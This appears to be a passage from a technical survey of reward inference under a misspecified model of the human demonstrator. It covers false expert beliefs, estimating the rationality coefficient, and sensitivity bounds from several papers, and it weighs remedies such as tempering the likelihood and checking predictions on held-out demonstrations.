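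Even a rational expert can mislead the learner by holding false beliefs about the world. Suppose a nearly perfect expert crosses a patch of ice to save 4 steps, and the true chance of a fall is 20%. If the expert knows this, it must consider a fall less bad than 4/0.2 = 20 extra steps. If it believes the chance is 1%, it could consider a fall as bad as 400 extra steps. A robot that assumes the expert knows the true chance will treat a serious accident as a minor delay. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their control over random events.

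Some false assumptions about a demonstrator's beliefs matter less over time. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), the demonstrator is still learning which of four options is best, and the observer is wrong about how uncertain the demonstrator was at the start. The resulting errors are largest early on and generally shrink as the demonstrator's experience outweighs its initial beliefs. This may not happen with the expert on the ice, who may never fall and so may never learn the true risk.

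### A low β as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to detect that no hypothesis fits. The learner infers the rationality coefficient β along with the reward, instead of fixing it. If the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every hypothesis, the inferred β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for help. At β = 0 every hypothesis makes the same predictions, so the demonstrations leave the prior unchanged.

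In the coffee example, the best-fitting β is 0.42 for "laptop" and 0 for "length only". If each hypothesis uses its own best β, the data favour "laptop" by only about 5 to 1, instead of 9 million to 1. But if the learner had seen only the 15 trips with the laptop next to the person, the best β for "laptop" would have been 0.94, almost the true value, and the learner would have seen no sign of a problem.

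Bobu and colleagues found both patterns with real people. Twelve volunteers guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner represented three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It computed a posterior over 19 ways of weighting them and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

When the volunteers had to keep the cup away from the laptop, the posterior for 10 of the 12 demonstrations put high probability on the right weights with a high β. When the learner used all 12 demonstrations together, β was lower because two volunteers came too close to the laptop, but the learner still found the right weights. When the volunteers had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not one of the learner's features, the posterior spread over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

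The method failed on some trips from a different starting position. Several volunteers who were protecting their bodies also happened to keep clear of the laptop, and the learner inferred with high confidence from such a demonstration that the laptop was what mattered. Others passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all twelve combined, confidence stayed low, although "laptop" had somewhat more support than the other explanations.

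The opposite problem appeared when the volunteers had to keep the cup close to the table. The learner's model included this feature, but its ideal trajectory moved the cup down to the table at once, while most people lowered it gradually. The result was unclear from a single demonstration but clear from all twelve together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. It can also wrongly treat a missing feature as slight noise, especially when the class is so large that some hypothesis will fit almost any demonstration.

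They also tested a version for physical corrections, in which another 12 people pushed the arm while it was moving. Estimating β led to significantly better behaviour than a fixed β when the corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, but there was no significant difference when the robot had the feature. This version kept only a MAP estimate of the weights, so its advantage came from estimating β and not from keeping a posterior over rewards.

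### Inferring what the expert believes

A learner can also treat the expert's beliefs as unknown. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward together with the expert's internal model of the dynamics, meaning what the expert thinks each action will lead to. Their score for a reward and a dynamics model is

log-probability of the expert's actions + λ × log-probability of the recorded transitions,

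where λ expresses how accurate the designer believes the expert's model to be. They call the second term a prior, although it uses the recordings. They set out a full posterior but compute its MAP estimate, and note that approximating the posterior would be feasible.

An expert's reward and its beliefs about the dynamics are hard to separate, because the expert may choose an action for its high reward or out of false optimism about where it leads. Wei and colleagues tested this on a 5×5 grid with 100 demonstrations. With λ = 0.001, the learned dynamics included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, and the learned reward was high far from the goal. With λ = 0.5 or 10, the dynamics included fewer impossible moves and the reward was concentrated near the goal.

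Wei and colleagues' two algorithms did better than earlier methods in six of nine settings on simulated walking robots. They attribute this to a side effect of a large λ, which keeps the learned dynamics accurate where there are data and makes them pessimistic elsewhere, so the robot plans for the worst case in unfamiliar states. But the experts were also simulated, and they leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

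For the expert on the ice, a large λ would again lead to the conclusion that a fall costs less than 20 steps. A small λ would leave the cost uncertain, but a MAP estimate would still give only one combination of belief and cost. The full posterior would be useful again here, because it would show that a fall might cost anything up to 400 steps. But even a posterior depends on assumptions that we can't check from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both a person's reward and how their behaviour relates to it.

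### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

Researchers disagree about how much damage a slightly wrong model of the expert can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result for each side. When actions are continuous, they construct an expert arbitrarily close to the learner's model whose demonstrations lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The construction changes the expert's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

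Hong and colleagues' positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in those parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the expert's behaviour and the model's predictions, so a better model gives a proportionally tighter bound. In simulations with false beliefs about dynamics or with short-sighted experts, small model errors led to small reward errors. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game with demonstrations from 10 people who tended to misjudge gravity.

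Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently the rewards rank policies. They prove that if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

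The reason is the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described. The learner can add v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) to the reward without changing the predicted behaviour. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.90 when the true value is 0.91, and v is 10,000 at one tile. Under the true discount factor, the added terms no longer cancel, and every step onto that tile earns a spurious reward of (0.91 − 0.90) × 10,000 = 100.

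Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data identify a single reward, and they test cases with one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A prior that favours small rewards would also make v = 10,000 very improbable, so Skalse and Abate's theorem is more about what a learner can't rule out than about what usually happens. But Hong and colleagues' bound can be too loose to be useful. With the same two discount factors, four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, it only limits the KL divergence to about 8.9. By comparison, the divergence is only 1.4 between an expert who always takes the same action and a model that picks among the four at random.

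A wrong β is less harmful when the whole reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner that knows a softmax expert's exact policy will rank all policies correctly whatever β it assumes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the wrong β only rescales the reward. But when a learner already knows the reward and wants to infer constraints, the β it assumes still affects how much it infers from an avoided tile.

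*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that when rewards are learned from comparisons using an inexact model of the world, the resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs about the state. Halving the bias therefore requires cutting that error to about a quarter.

### What the remedies cost

A wider class works well if it includes the right feature and the demonstrations are varied enough. Suppose the designer of the coffee robot adds a third hypothesis, "person", with a prior probability of 1%. After the 20 trips, its posterior probability is 89%. After only the 15 trips with the laptop next to the person, it would still be about 2%, because "person" and "laptop" predict the same behaviour there. Someone has to think of each added feature, and each one takes more computation, gives the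 prior more influence and makes it easier for a wrong hypothesis to fit by accident. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) looks for policies that do well under every reward in a class, but it assumes that the true reward is in the class.

Another option is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power below one, so that each demonstration counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the odds for "laptop" after 20 trips are about 5 to 1 instead of 9 million to 1. This only delays the problem, since 200 trips in the same proportions would bring the odds back to 9 million to 1. If the class does contain the truth, the learner needs ten times as many demonstrations to become equally sure of it. Inferring β, as Bobu and colleagues do, weakens the evidence only when the fit is poor, but a correlated feature can make a wrong hypothesis fit well.

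A designer can also check the learner's predictions against demonstrations left out of training. If the learner trains on the 15 trips with the laptop next to the person, it predicts an 88% chance of a detour on each of the other five trips. The person takes the short route on four of them. If "laptop" were right, the chance of at least four short trips would be about 1 in 1,100. The designer then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a missing feature, a careless expert or a false belief.

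The check uses up five demonstrations that the learner could have trained on, and it works only because they come from a different situation. If the laptop had been next to the person on all 20 trips, holding some trips back would not have revealed the mistake.
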